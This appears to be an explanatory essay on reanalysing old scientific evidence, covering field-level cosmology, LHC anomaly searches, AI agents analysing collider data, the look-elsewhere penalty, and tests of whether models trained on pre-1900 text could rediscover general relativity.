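Cosmologists also have to choose between a summary and the full record. They want to know $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly gravity has distributed matter through the universe. Surveys map only galaxies, which clump $b$ times as strongly as matter, and $b$ is unknown. The usual summary is the *power spectrum*, which measures how strongly galaxies clump at each length scale. On large scales it depends on $b$ and $\sigma_8$ only through their product, so $b=2$ with $\sigma_8=0.4$ fits exactly as well as $b=1$ with $\sigma_8=0.8$.

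The map contains enough information to answer the question that the summary leaves underdetermined. Galaxies and matter fall together under gravity, and their movement leaves a pattern that depends on $\sigma_8$ in a different way. In *field-level inference*, a computer proposes a density for every point of the early universe, calculates how gravity would change it, compares the result with the whole map, and repeats this until it has many proposals that fit.

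In *How much information can be extracted from galaxy clustering*, Nguyen, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) analysed the whole map of a simulated region about nine billion light years across. They also analysed the region using two summaries, the power spectrum and the *bispectrum*, which does for triples of points what the power spectrum does for pairs. The uncertainty in $\sigma_8$ fell from 20.0 percent with the summaries to 5.7 percent with the whole map, and from 17.0 to 3.3 percent when they included slightly finer detail. Getting the smaller of those gains from a bigger survey would take about 12 times as much sky. In a second simulation, the uncertainty fell by smaller factors of 1.9 and 2.5.

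Other cosmologists dispute the size of the gain. Akitsu, Simonović and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmology inference with perturbative forward modeling at the field level*, found an improvement of at most about 20 percent in a wide range of tests, equivalent to having perhaps one and a half times the data. They point to differences in how the earlier team analysed the summaries. Nikolac, Schmidt and Tucci (2026), in *Field-level vs summaries*, compared the two approaches in a simpler model with adjustable conditions. The approaches did equally well when the map had only the simplest kind of randomness, which the power spectrum describes completely. The advantage of the full map grew as gravity-like effects became stronger and as noise fell. The gain could plausibly be large for some surveys and small for others, but this result does not settle the dispute about any particular survey.

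Elsewhere the gains are moderate. *Towards Practical Field-Level Inference for Weak Lensing* (2026) finds that using more than the power spectrum of maps of how matter bends light roughly halves the range of possible answers. *Field-Level Inference from Galaxies* (2026) reports tighter measurements of a ripple in the spacing of galaxies that cosmologists use to measure distances. It also lists complications of real surveys, such as galaxies that a telescope misses because its optical fibres would collide.

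Fitting the full map is also more sensitive to errors in the model, because it uses every detail of the data, including those the model describes incorrectly. When Akitsu and colleagues fitted their maps with a wrong description of the noise, they got clearly wrong values.

Researchers have found new events in old recordings of gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time from colliding black holes. Scientists from the LIGO and Virgo detectors listed seven black hole mergers in the data from their second observing run, which ended in 2017. In 2019 Tejaswi Venumadhav, Barak Zackay and colleagues searched the public recordings with a more sensitive method and reported six more. They put the probability that the signal was real above 98 percent for three of these and between 50 and 80 percent for the others. The better analysis added substantially to the catalogue, though all six were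 a kind of event that physicists already knew about.

### Higgs pairs and the value of better calculations

Physicists have even improved the analysis of data that nobody has collected yet. A collision occasionally produces two Higgs bosons, at a rate that depends on how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. Physicists want to measure this *self-coupling* because it helps determine the shape of the energy field that fills empty space. The High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade, will give each detector about 20 times as much data as it recorded from 2015 to 2018. It should start in 2030, according to *Combination of searches for nonresonant Higgs boson pair production in proton-proton collisions* (2025).

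In 2019 physicists expected ATLAS and CMS together to detect Higgs pairs with a significance of about 4σ in the data planned for the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC). In March 2025 the two collaborations' *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections* raised this to more than 7σ for the same amount of data. The collaborations attribute much of the improvement to neural networks that better recognise the sprays of particles from bottom quarks. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for Europe's strategy for particle physics, puts the expected precision on the Higgs self-coupling at 27 percent, almost twice as good as the estimate for the previous strategy.

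Some of this improvement comes from new data rather than better reasoning about fixed data. CMS, for instance, has improved its trigger, so it will record more of the relevant collisions. The projected 7σ also depends on cooperation between the experiments, because it assumes that in several channels each can match the sensitivity of the other's best technique. *Higgs trilinear coupling in the standard model effective field theory* (2025) gives 4.5σ for each experiment alone, and two independent results of that size would combine to only about 6.4σ.

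The *Physics Briefing Book* says that for many other properties of the Higgs boson, the largest expected uncertainties often come from the Standard Model predictions that physicists will compare with the data. More accurate predictions would make the same measurements more informative without any change to the detectors. But better analysis has not removed the need for new machines. *Prospects for precision Higgs boson measurements at a 10 TeV muon collider* (2026) still describes the upgraded LHC's sensitivity to the self-coupling as limited, and projects that measuring it to about a percent will require a new collider.

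### Searches without a chosen theory

Most searches at the LHC start from a theory that predicts a particular particle. In *anomaly detection*, physicists look instead for unusual collisions. One method uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the description of a collision and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct common collisions well, so a poor reconstruction marks an unusual one.

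Another method compares samples of collisions. A new particle that decays inside the detector tends to produce an excess of collisions at one mass. Physicists can train a network to tell collisions near that mass from collisions at neighbouring masses, without specifying which features should differ. If all the collisions come from the same known processes, the network should find little difference between the samples. If some come from a new particle, the network can learn the features that distinguish them and make the excess easier to see.

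ATLAS published a search of the second kind in 2020, and another in 2023 that used an autoencoder on its full 2015 to 2018 dataset of 140 inverse femtobarns. CMS published a search comparing several such methods in 2024. None of these searches found a significant excess. CMS has also put an autoencoder into the first stage of its trigger to keep some strange collisions that satisfy none of the usual rules.

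Searches of this kind can find things nobody predicted, but they are usually less sensitive to any given particle than a search designed for it. They also rest on assumptions, because someone has to decide which quantities describe a collision. The network cannot detect an anomaly that affects none of those quantities.

### AI agents that analyse collider data

AI agents can now do much of this work. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave Anthropic's Claude short instructions and public data from CMS and from ALEPH, a detector at the LHC's predecessor. The agents chose the collisions, estimated the backgrounds and uncertainties, and wrote up the results, while other agents reviewed their work. A person stepped in only before the agents looked at the real data in the region that mattered. Each analysis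 took about ten hours, including some time waiting for usage limits to reset.

The agents produced nine numbers that can be compared with published values, and eight were within 2σ. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4σ too low because of an imperfect correction. Some of the agreement means little because the agents' uncertainties were large. Their measurement of Higgs bosons that decay to tau particles was $1.20\pm1.13$, while the Standard Model predicts 1 and CMS had published $1.01\pm0.41$. One analysis measured a property of particle sprays that, as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had measured in electron-positron collisions. They call the result a candidate that others should check.

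The agent also corrected its Higgs measurement after seeing the result. Its first result from the real data was $0.34\pm1.20$. It traced this to an arbitrary assumption about a background, replaced the assumption with a measurement it had already made, and got 1.20. The change was reasonable, but an analyst who looks for mistakes only after a surprising answer will drift towards the expected one, and could miss a real deviation from the Standard Model.

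Many groups are building such systems. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) cites several from the past two years, including one for the BESIII experiment in Beijing. Moreno and colleagues describe agents that devised a sensible anomaly search on a practice data set without being told how. They also mention a benchmark of published LHC searches on which no agent reliably did better than an agent working with a physicist.

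*The FERMIACC* (Agrawal, Craig and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that automate the theorists' part of the search. They read an experimental paper and propose new particles to explain an excess in its data. One agent proposes a theory, a second criticises it, and a third repairs it. Standard physics software then checks whether the theory is consistent, simulates the collisions it predicts, and compares them with the published measurements. OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026) says this takes minutes instead of weeks.

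The group first tested the agents on a famous false alarm. In December 2015, ATLAS reported a 3.6σ excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, and CMS reported a 2.6σ excess at nearly the same mass. Theorists wrote more than 500 papers to explain them. The agents reproduced most of the main kinds of explanation, although those papers were probably in their training data. For two newer excesses of 3.9σ in CMS data, they proposed explanations that Agrawal and colleagues had not seen elsewhere. In both cases, however, the agents chose an interaction so weak that the simulated signal was smaller than the observed excess.

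OpenAI presents the system as a way to resolve results like the 2015 excess quickly. The system could certainly have written the 500 explanations faster, but that would not have shown that the excess was a statistical fluctuation. The excess disappeared in 2016, after the LHC had produced about four times as many new collisions as in 2015. Agrawal and colleagues are more careful, writing that the trouble in particle physics is having "altogether too many" theories that fit, and that progress will take new data as well as better use of the old.

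None of the searches, methods or agents described here has found physics beyond the Standard Model. Semafor's *CERN scientists use AI to reevaluate physics theories* (March 2026) reported that existing theories still hold up and that physicists at CERN hope AI will suggest theories nobody has imagined.

### The penalty for searching widely

Anyone who searches enough places will almost certainly find something odd by chance. If there is no new physics, the chance of an excess of at least 3σ in any one place is $p=0.00135$. In $N$ independent places, the average number of false alarms is $Np$, which is 1.35 for 1,000 places. The chance of at least one false alarm in those 1,000 places is 74 percent, by the same formula as the chance that at least one of many AI agents solves a problem.

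Physicists distinguish the *local* significance of an excess, calculated as if the search had looked only in that place, from its *global* significance, which accounts for all the places searched. The ATLAS excess at 750 GeV was 3.6σ locally but only 2.0σ globally, as if ATLAS had looked in about 140 independent places. An excess with a global significance of 2.0σ or more turns up by chance in about one search in 44, and the LHC experiments have done hundreds of searches.

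A reasoner that generates hypotheses quickly faces this problem on a much larger scale. The table covers the case where each hypothesis predicts an excess in a different, independent place and the data contain no real signal.

| Hypotheses tested | Average number of false alarms at 3σ | Significance needed to keep the chance of any false alarm to 1% | Data needed, compared with one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
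| 1 | 0.001 | 2.3σ | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 4.3σ | 3.4 times |
| 1 million | 1,350 | 5.6σ | 5.8 times |
| 1 billion | 1.35 million | 6.7σ | 8.3 times |

At a fixed standard of 3σ, a reasoner who thinks of more hypotheses mainly makes more mistakes. The standard can be raised to prevent this, and testing a billion hypotheses then takes only about eight times as much data as testing one. Likelihood ratios give a similar answer. If the Standard Model is right, the chance that the data favour a given rival by a factor of $R$ or more is at most $1/R$. A factor of 1,000, which was enough for the gambler with one suspect coin, is therefore not enough for someone who has tried 1,000 rivals. Each tenfold increase in the number of rivals raises the required factor tenfold, which adds about 2.3 on the logarithmic scale used for the coin.

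This assumes that the reasoner knows how many hypotheses it has tried, which is hard to determine if it looked at the data before inventing a theory to fit. The count should include everything it would have tried had the data looked different. Writing 500 explanations of a single excess does not change how likely that excess is to be real. The count grows when someone searches for the other signals that those explanations predict.

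The table also assumes that the expected background is exactly right. If a simulation overestimates one kind of collision by 2 percent, the mismatch will pass any threshold given enough data, and a thorough search is very likely to find it. Many of the anomalies that a tireless reasoner reports may therefore be real mismatches caused by errors in the simulation.

### Held-out data

A reasoner that sets aside half of the data doesn't need to count the hypotheses it tries on the other half. It explores the first half freely, writes down its best few hypotheses, and tests only those on the second half. If it searches 1,000 places in the first half at 3σ, on average 1.35 false alarms survive. Testing those at 3σ in the second half leaves about 0.002.

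Holding back half the data reduces sensitivity. An effect that would typically reach 5σ in all the data reaches only about 3.5σ in each half, and has about a 50 percent chance of passing both tests. A single search of all the data, with a threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate, would find it about 64 percent of the time. Holding data back is better mainly when nobody can count the hypotheses accurately, as is usual when a reasoner invents them as it goes along.

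*Cross-validation* wastes less data by using each part in turn for evaluation and the rest for training. ATLAS split its simulated collisions into ten parts and evaluated each part only with networks trained on the other nine. Otherwise the networks' predictions would have been overconfident for collisions used to train them.

Held-out data also become a weaker test when they are reused. If an agent tests a hypothesis on the second half, revises it and tests it again, it is fitting the second half too. An AI model trained on the physics literature can already roughly predict the published measurements, so hiding half of a public data set from it may achieve little. The safest test for its ideas is data that were still unpublished when its training ended.

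## Testing whether a new theory can be reached from old evidence

Reanalysis mostly tests theories already proposed. Researchers can study whether a better reasoner could reach a new theory from old evidence by using a case where the answer is known. The usual choice is general relativity, which Einstein worked out between 1907 and 1915 with almost no new measurements of gravity. Historians know what evidence he had, and AI researchers have begun to train models only on old text to see whether they can repeat such discoveries.

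### What Einstein had between 1907 and 1915

Einstein started from his 1905 theory of special relativity. It implies that no signal travels faster than light and that observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. In Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on the Earth depends on where the Sun is now, although its light takes over eight minutes to arrive. Since observers disagree about what "now" means at the Sun, Newton's law cannot hold exactly for all of them.

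He also knew that all bodies fall equally fast. A body's *gravitational mass* $m_g$ determines how hard gravity pulls on it, and its *inertial mass* $m_i$ determines how strongly it resists acceleration, so in a field of strength $g$ it accelerates at

$$a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g.$$

By then Loránd Eötvös had shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion. Any new theory also had to reduce to Newton's law for slow bodies in weak gravity, where that law worked extremely well.

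Finally, there was Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of them. A physicist who knew only that relativity must change Newton's law could estimate the size of the effect. For an orbit of average radius $a$ and eccentricity $e$ around a mass $M$, the natural unit for a relativistic turn is

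$$\frac{2\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

per orbit, which for Mercury comes to 14.3 arcseconds a century. The unexplained 43 is three times that, so it was about the right size for a relativistic effect.

Several theories met the other requirements. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published one that was consistent with special relativity, had all bodies fall at the same rate, and agreed with Newton's theory for weak gravity and slow speeds. It was much simpler than Einstein's theory. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of their own theory that year.

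| Theory | Fits special relativity | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century (observed: 43) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | No | 0 | 0.87 arcseconds, if light falls like matter |
| Nordström (1913) | Yes | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann (1913) | Yes | 18 | 0.87 arcseconds |
| General relativity (1915) | Yes | 43 | 1.75 arcseconds |

Of the four, only general relativity correctly predicts how much Mercury's orbit turns without assuming extra matter near the Sun. Assuming that gravity is the curvature of spacetime also leaves little freedom in choosing the equations. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions, if the equations conserve energy locally and contain no derivatives higher than the second, they must be Einstein's, with two constants left to measure.

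### What Mercury and the eclipse were worth

In November 1915 Einstein cited a measured value of 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, for the unexplained precession of Mercury's orbit, and general relativity predicted a value close to that. Suppose the rival explanation is Newton's law plus some unseen matter, and that this could have produced any value from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The likelihood ratio is then about 7 in favour of general relativity, because values near the measured one were much less probable under the rival.

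Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction", because the theory gave the right number without any adjustment, but says that physicists still wanted a real prediction. In probability theory, evidence does not support a theory any less just because it was known first. However, a theorist who already knows the evidence may have tried many theories and kept the one that fitted. Einstein did count Mercury against his 1913 draft theory, but he had tried only a few theories, so this selection weakens the evidence only slightly.

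British astronomers tested the prediction by measuring the bending of starlight at two places during the solar eclipse of May 1919. The best instrument at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds. Given its stated error, this result favours Einstein's value over 0.87 arcseconds by about 100 million to 1. The plates from Príncipe, off the African coast, gave 1.61 arcseconds with a much larger error, so they favour Einstein's value by only about 4 to 1.

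The first figure is only as reliable as its error estimate. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. Its star images were out of focus, probably because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror, so the astronomers set that result aside. The Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured those plates with modern equipment in 1979 and obtained 1.55 ± 0.34. Many later observations have confirmed Einstein's prediction. The eclipse mainly counted against keeping Newton's law and explaining Mercury's orbit with hidden matter, since hidden matter that adds 43 arcseconds per century to Mercury's precession would not double the bending of light.

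### Neptune and Vulcan

Hidden matter was a reasonable guess because it had already explained another planet's motion. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle found Neptune in Berlin in September 1846, on his first night of looking, within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

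In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turned 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, and when a country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier named the supposed planet Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for about fifty years, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

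The reasoning was the same both times, and the orbits alone could not have shown which inference was right. A suitable planet would explain Mercury's motion perfectly, so on that evidence its likelihood ratio against a new law of gravity was about 1. Telescope searches provided the evidence needed to decide. If each of ten searches had an even chance of finding Vulcan, ten failures would cut the odds that it existed by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. By 1906 Hugo von Seeliger was proposing a cloud of faint dust instead, which was harder to rule out.

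Others tried changing the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit about 140 arcseconds a century too far, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out a discrepancy that large.

### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make the leap

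In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind uses this history to argue that today's language models could not have invented general relativity. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds: *deduction* is working out what follows from given rules, *induction* is finding a rule that fits many observations, and *abduction* is inventing an explanation for something surprising.

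Zahavy argues that induction would have failed to produce general relativity because there was too little to learn from. Newton's theory predicted almost everything correctly, so a program that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had practically no error to reduce. It would have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Deduction cannot supply axioms because it starts from them. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy traces to physical imagination. Einstein pictured a man falling from a roof, who would feel no weight. Later he pictured a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects hit the floor together exactly as on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing, which is the *equivalence principle*.

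Zahavy thinks that this step depended on a bodily sense of falling, which a system trained on text does not have. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks language models can do an easier kind of abduction, choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms, but not the harder kind, where no one has yet put the explanation into words. He proposes using a *world model*, a program that simulates physical surroundings and lets an AI system act in them, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

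He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given the physical assumptions that Einstein had in 1915.

### The clash between two theories as evidence

The claim that evidence was scarce is based only on measurements of gravity. Someone who was 95 percent sure of special relativity could give Newton's exact law a probability of at most 5 percent, however well it had predicted the planets' motions, because the two cannot both be exactly true. There was plenty of evidence for special relativity from light and electromagnetism. So there was a large error to reduce, but it was a conflict between the two theories that did not show up in the predictions of either.

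Zahavy says this conflict motivated Einstein, and that an AI could plausibly notice it, much as it notices a bug in a program. Other people noticed it too. In 1905, the year of Einstein's own paper, Henri Poincaré proposed a law of gravity that obeyed relativity, and Nordström and others followed. Zahavy answers that finding an error is different from fixing it. Nordström's theory shows that this is correct, since it removed the conflict and was still wrong.

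Evidence also supported the fix. Newton's theory doesn't require inertial and gravitational mass to be equal. If every ratio between 0 and 2 were equally likely, the chance of a ratio within a billionth of 1 would be about one in a billion. A ratio that close to 1 therefore favors a theory that requires equality over one that leaves the ratio free, by a factor of about a billion. Newton had already used pendulums to check the equality to one part in a thousand, so evidence worth a factor of 1,000 was available for over two centuries before anyone built a theory on it.

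Reaching general relativity probably doesn't require a bodily sense of falling. Einstein's route to the theory needn't be the only one, and from the 1950s Richard Feynman and other particle physicists found another way to his equations. They treated gravity as a field in flat spacetime, rather like electromagnetism, and required it to act on all energy, including its own. They already knew the answer, though, so their work doesn't show that anyone would have got there first by that route.

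Better reasoning could also have produced general relativity in 1913, two years earlier than it was found. By early that year Grossmann had written down equations very close to the final ones. According to Zahavy, he and Einstein dropped them because a mistaken assumption about unchanging gravitational fields led them to believe, wrongly, that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law. They spent two more years on a worse theory, although they needed no new measurement to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks present systems could find this sort of error.

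Zahavy is probably right that fitting curves to planetary data would never have produced Einstein's theory. But Einstein's biography is poor evidence for Zahavy's stronger claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap, because that claim is about machines. Zahavy wrote in January 2026, before most of that year's mathematical results. Alpöge credited Claude with the most surprising step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This weakens Zahavy's claim but doesn't refute it, because physical intuition may matter less in mathematics.

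### Training a model only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People often call this the *Einstein test*.

One detailed design adds safeguards, such as having a committee of experts pick the historical discovery without telling the developers which one. The committee also assembles everything known before the discovery. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the day were stuck on, and try not to point to the clues that later proved important. The model may ask for experiments, and a team of assistants supplies the result if people could have obtained it at the time. Otherwise, the model has to design a feasible experiment for the team to carry out. The model passes if its theory is better than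 the historical one or formally equivalent to it.

The cutoff date determines how much of general relativity a model would still have to discover. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a first calculation of the bending of light in June 1911. A model given all the physics of 1911 would start with special relativity and half of the leap that Zahavy describes, and would mainly have to find the mathematics. A model given only the physics known by 1900 would have to discover special relativity first.

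### Michael Hla's GPT-1900

Michael Hla made the best-known attempt so far in his project Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 22 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words) written before 1900. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 700 times as much text.

According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model further on physics texts and then on physics questions and answers. In the last stage, which he called contradiction training, he used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for better answers. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about three pages.

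Hla then gave the model descriptions of the landmark experiments that led to modern physics and examined its responses. By his account, its better answers described light as made up of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The model produced neither quantum mechanics nor relativity, and he judged it too small to reason meaningfully.

The two sentences are striking, but they are weak evidence. Books from before 1900 often discuss Newton's idea that light consists of particles, and chemists of the time often wrote about definite quantities. A model that strings together familiar phrases will sometimes produce a statement a modern reader recognises as correct. To rule this out, we would have to count how often the model produces such statements in response to unrelated experiments, and how often it produces wrong statements worded just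 as confidently.

According to the model card, the published version is the training snapshot that scored highest on the physics evaluation. The card also recommends version 11 as the best performer and suggests adjusting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to get good results. These are all normal practices in building a model, so an evaluation can easily end up helping to choose the model, as it did here. The evaluation is then much like held-out data that physicists have used more than once.

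### Larger models with early cut-off dates

Others have built larger models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. A group of economic historians has trained the Ranke-4B models, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

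No one has yet published a test of talkie or TypewriterLM on relativity, though both teams mention the idea. The closest test so far is on programming. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For the best one, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to make the function that shifts them back.

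Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on school science questions and on recall of historical events before each model's cut-off. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science questions.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 22% | 0% |
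| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | not tested |

The science scores are for the basic versions, without Hla's extra physics training. But a model that does no better than chance on the harder school science questions is still a poor test of whether a language model could make Einstein's leap. If a model this weak would fail whether or not larger language models could succeed, its failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and cannot support Zahavy's claim.

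Part of the weakness comes from the training text. Software that reads scanned pages makes so many mistakes that, in experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on its raw output learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. The text also includes very little physics. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus, which is entirely in English. Einstein wrote in German, and the mathematics that Grossmann found for him was mostly in German, French and Italian, so a model trained on this corpus lacks much of what Einstein could read.

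### Leaks from the future

A success could also be misleading if the model had picked up later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned who was president in 1936 and some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced its knowledge of both events to journals that began before 1913 and kept publishing. A library had dated these journals by their first year.

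Suppose a model with the required ability would pass the Einstein test half the time, and one without it would pass once in 1,000 tries if its training text contained nothing on relativity. Passing then gives a likelihood ratio of 500 in favor of the ability. If a few stray pages on relativity let the weaker model pass once in ten tries, the ratio drops to 5.

It is difficult to check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data. Developers often measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events, and this does fall after the cut-off date. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, found a similar fall in models of old text without that cut-off, including one trained on the history used in the test. Developers can also ask a model about later events directly. GPT-1900 gave no fully correct answer about anything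 after 1900, but it could recall only 6 percent of earlier events, so it may have trained on later text that it could not recall.

Researchers also use modern models in the training. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge and improve talkie's conversation, and after this training a smaller version responded in lists. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from text that modern models wrote without restrictions. For TypewriterLM, they limited the answers to words from a source written before 1913 and a short list of function words, though Claude wrote many of the questions.

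It may be easier to test a strong modern model on disguised history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test with a model of 20 billion parameters. In each of five episodes, three historical and two invented, the model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time when the text named the people and quantities, and 48 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers renamed everything. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognizable whatever the letters stand for.

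A third option is to use discoveries that appeared after a modern model's training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) builds research tasks from 30 recent papers and reports that AI agents struggle with work published after their training. This approach avoids the shortage of text, but companies rarely disclose exactly what their models were trained on. It also tests ordinary research, because scientific revolutions are too rare to expect one soon after a model's training ends. The agents tested date from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

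### Hints and hindsight

Even a model trained on no later physics gets help from whoever writes the prompt. A physicist in 1900 faced hundreds of puzzling results, most of which turned out to be experimental errors or minor details. A tester who describes only the experiments that led to relativity has already done much of the work of picking out the results that matter. If one anomaly in 1,000 matters, pointing to it supplies about 10 bits of information. A fairer prompt would mix the important results with others that led nowhere, such as the N-rays that French physicists thought they had discovered in 1903.

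Hindsight also affects which problems are chosen for the test. Everyone picks discoveries that succeeded, so the evidence of the time was enough to suggest the right theory to at least one person. Rediscovering relativity would show that a model can solve problems when the evidence is sufficient, but nobody knows whether it is sufficient for today's open problems. The test would be more useful if it included cases like Vulcan, where the sensible answer in 1860 was to keep looking, and if the model had to choose between general relativity and Nordström's theory before it saw any figure for Mercury.

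### AI's path through physics

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think AI research has been moving away from this sort of discovery. In their account, human physics began by predicting patterns, such as eclipses, then found laws that fit the data, such as Kepler's, and later developed theories built on principles, such as relativity. AI has gone the other way, from early programs that searched for explicit equations to its best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, which predict very accurately without giving a law that people can read.

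They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and find no example of AI producing a new framework. They argue that AI lacks the ability to pose the right question and to judge which odd idea is worth years of work. Einstein held on to one such idea for nearly a decade, whereas companies train language models to give answers that most experts would find reasonable.

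The reversal holds for the examples they choose, though they say it reflects what researchers found useful and is not a law of nature. Newer language models fit it less well because they work with explicit formulas and proofs. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics at an average cost of under $3 each, and that the physicists found mistakes in some of their own solutions when they checked. But those problems tested known methods. These models still find it harder to choose an important problem and to know when to change direction, the gap that Shalyt and colleagues describe. A physicist's preprint on quantum gravity, written with Astra, has not yet closed that gap, and IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that reactions to it were mixed.

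Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI systems on artificial worlds with hidden laws. No book contains these laws, and testers can make as many worlds as they like, including some with too little evidence to identify the law. If systems could find simple theories in such worlds, or rediscover old ones from clean text, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would take that as a sign that the obstacle may lie in physics itself. The remaining theories might be too complex, or impossible to test with available experiments.

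## Judging a theory of quantum gravity without new measurements

The hardest current case is quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory. Each theory has passed every test so far. Physicists have several proposals for uniting them, but almost no existing measurement favours one over another.

### Why the two theories need reconciling

In general relativity, mass and energy curve spacetime, and each piece of matter has a definite place. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a *superposition* of two places, with some probability of being found in each. Neither theory alone determines which way the particle's gravity pulls on nearby objects before it is found in one place. The theories also conflict at the centre of a black hole. General relativity predicts that curvature becomes infinite there, but quantum effects should matter long before it does.

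An obvious remedy is to treat gravity like the other forces, so that ripples in spacetime come in packets called *gravitons*, as light comes in photons. At low energies this works and gives definite predictions. For example, the gravitational energy of two masses a distance $r$ apart gains a quantum correction of

$$\frac{41}{10\pi}\,\frac{G\hbar}{r^2c^3}$$

as a fraction of the whole, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. At a millimetre, that is about $3\times10^{-64}$. Theorists largely agree on this number, and nobody has any prospect of measuring it.

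At higher energies the method fails. The predictions come as a series of ever more elaborate corrections, and some of these are infinite. Theorists can cancel the infinities only by adding new constants to the theory, and every further level of correction needs more of them. Someone would have to measure each constant. Near the *Planck energy*,

$$E_P=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar c^5}{G}}\approx1.2\times10^{19}\ \text{GeV},$$

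all the corrections matter about equally, so the theory predicts nothing there. The Planck energy is roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol, but in a single particle.

### What colliders can show

The Large Hadron Collider reaches $1.36\times10^4$ GeV, about one part in $10^{15}$ of the Planck energy. Many effects of quantum gravity should grow with the square of that ratio, which is about one part in $10^{30}$.

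Suppose such an effect changes the rate of one kind of collision by a fraction $\delta=10^{-30}$. Counting $N$ collisions provides evidence of about $N\delta^2/2$ on the logarithmic scale used for the coin, so a likelihood ratio of 1,000 takes about $10^{61}$ collisions. The LHC produces around two billion a second, so it would need more than $10^{44}$ years. The few times $10^{16}$ collisions it has produced so far provide evidence of about $10^{-44}$, so even an ideal reasoner with a record of them all would learn practically nothing. Reaching the Planck energy with the LHC's magnets would take a ring about 2,500 light years around.

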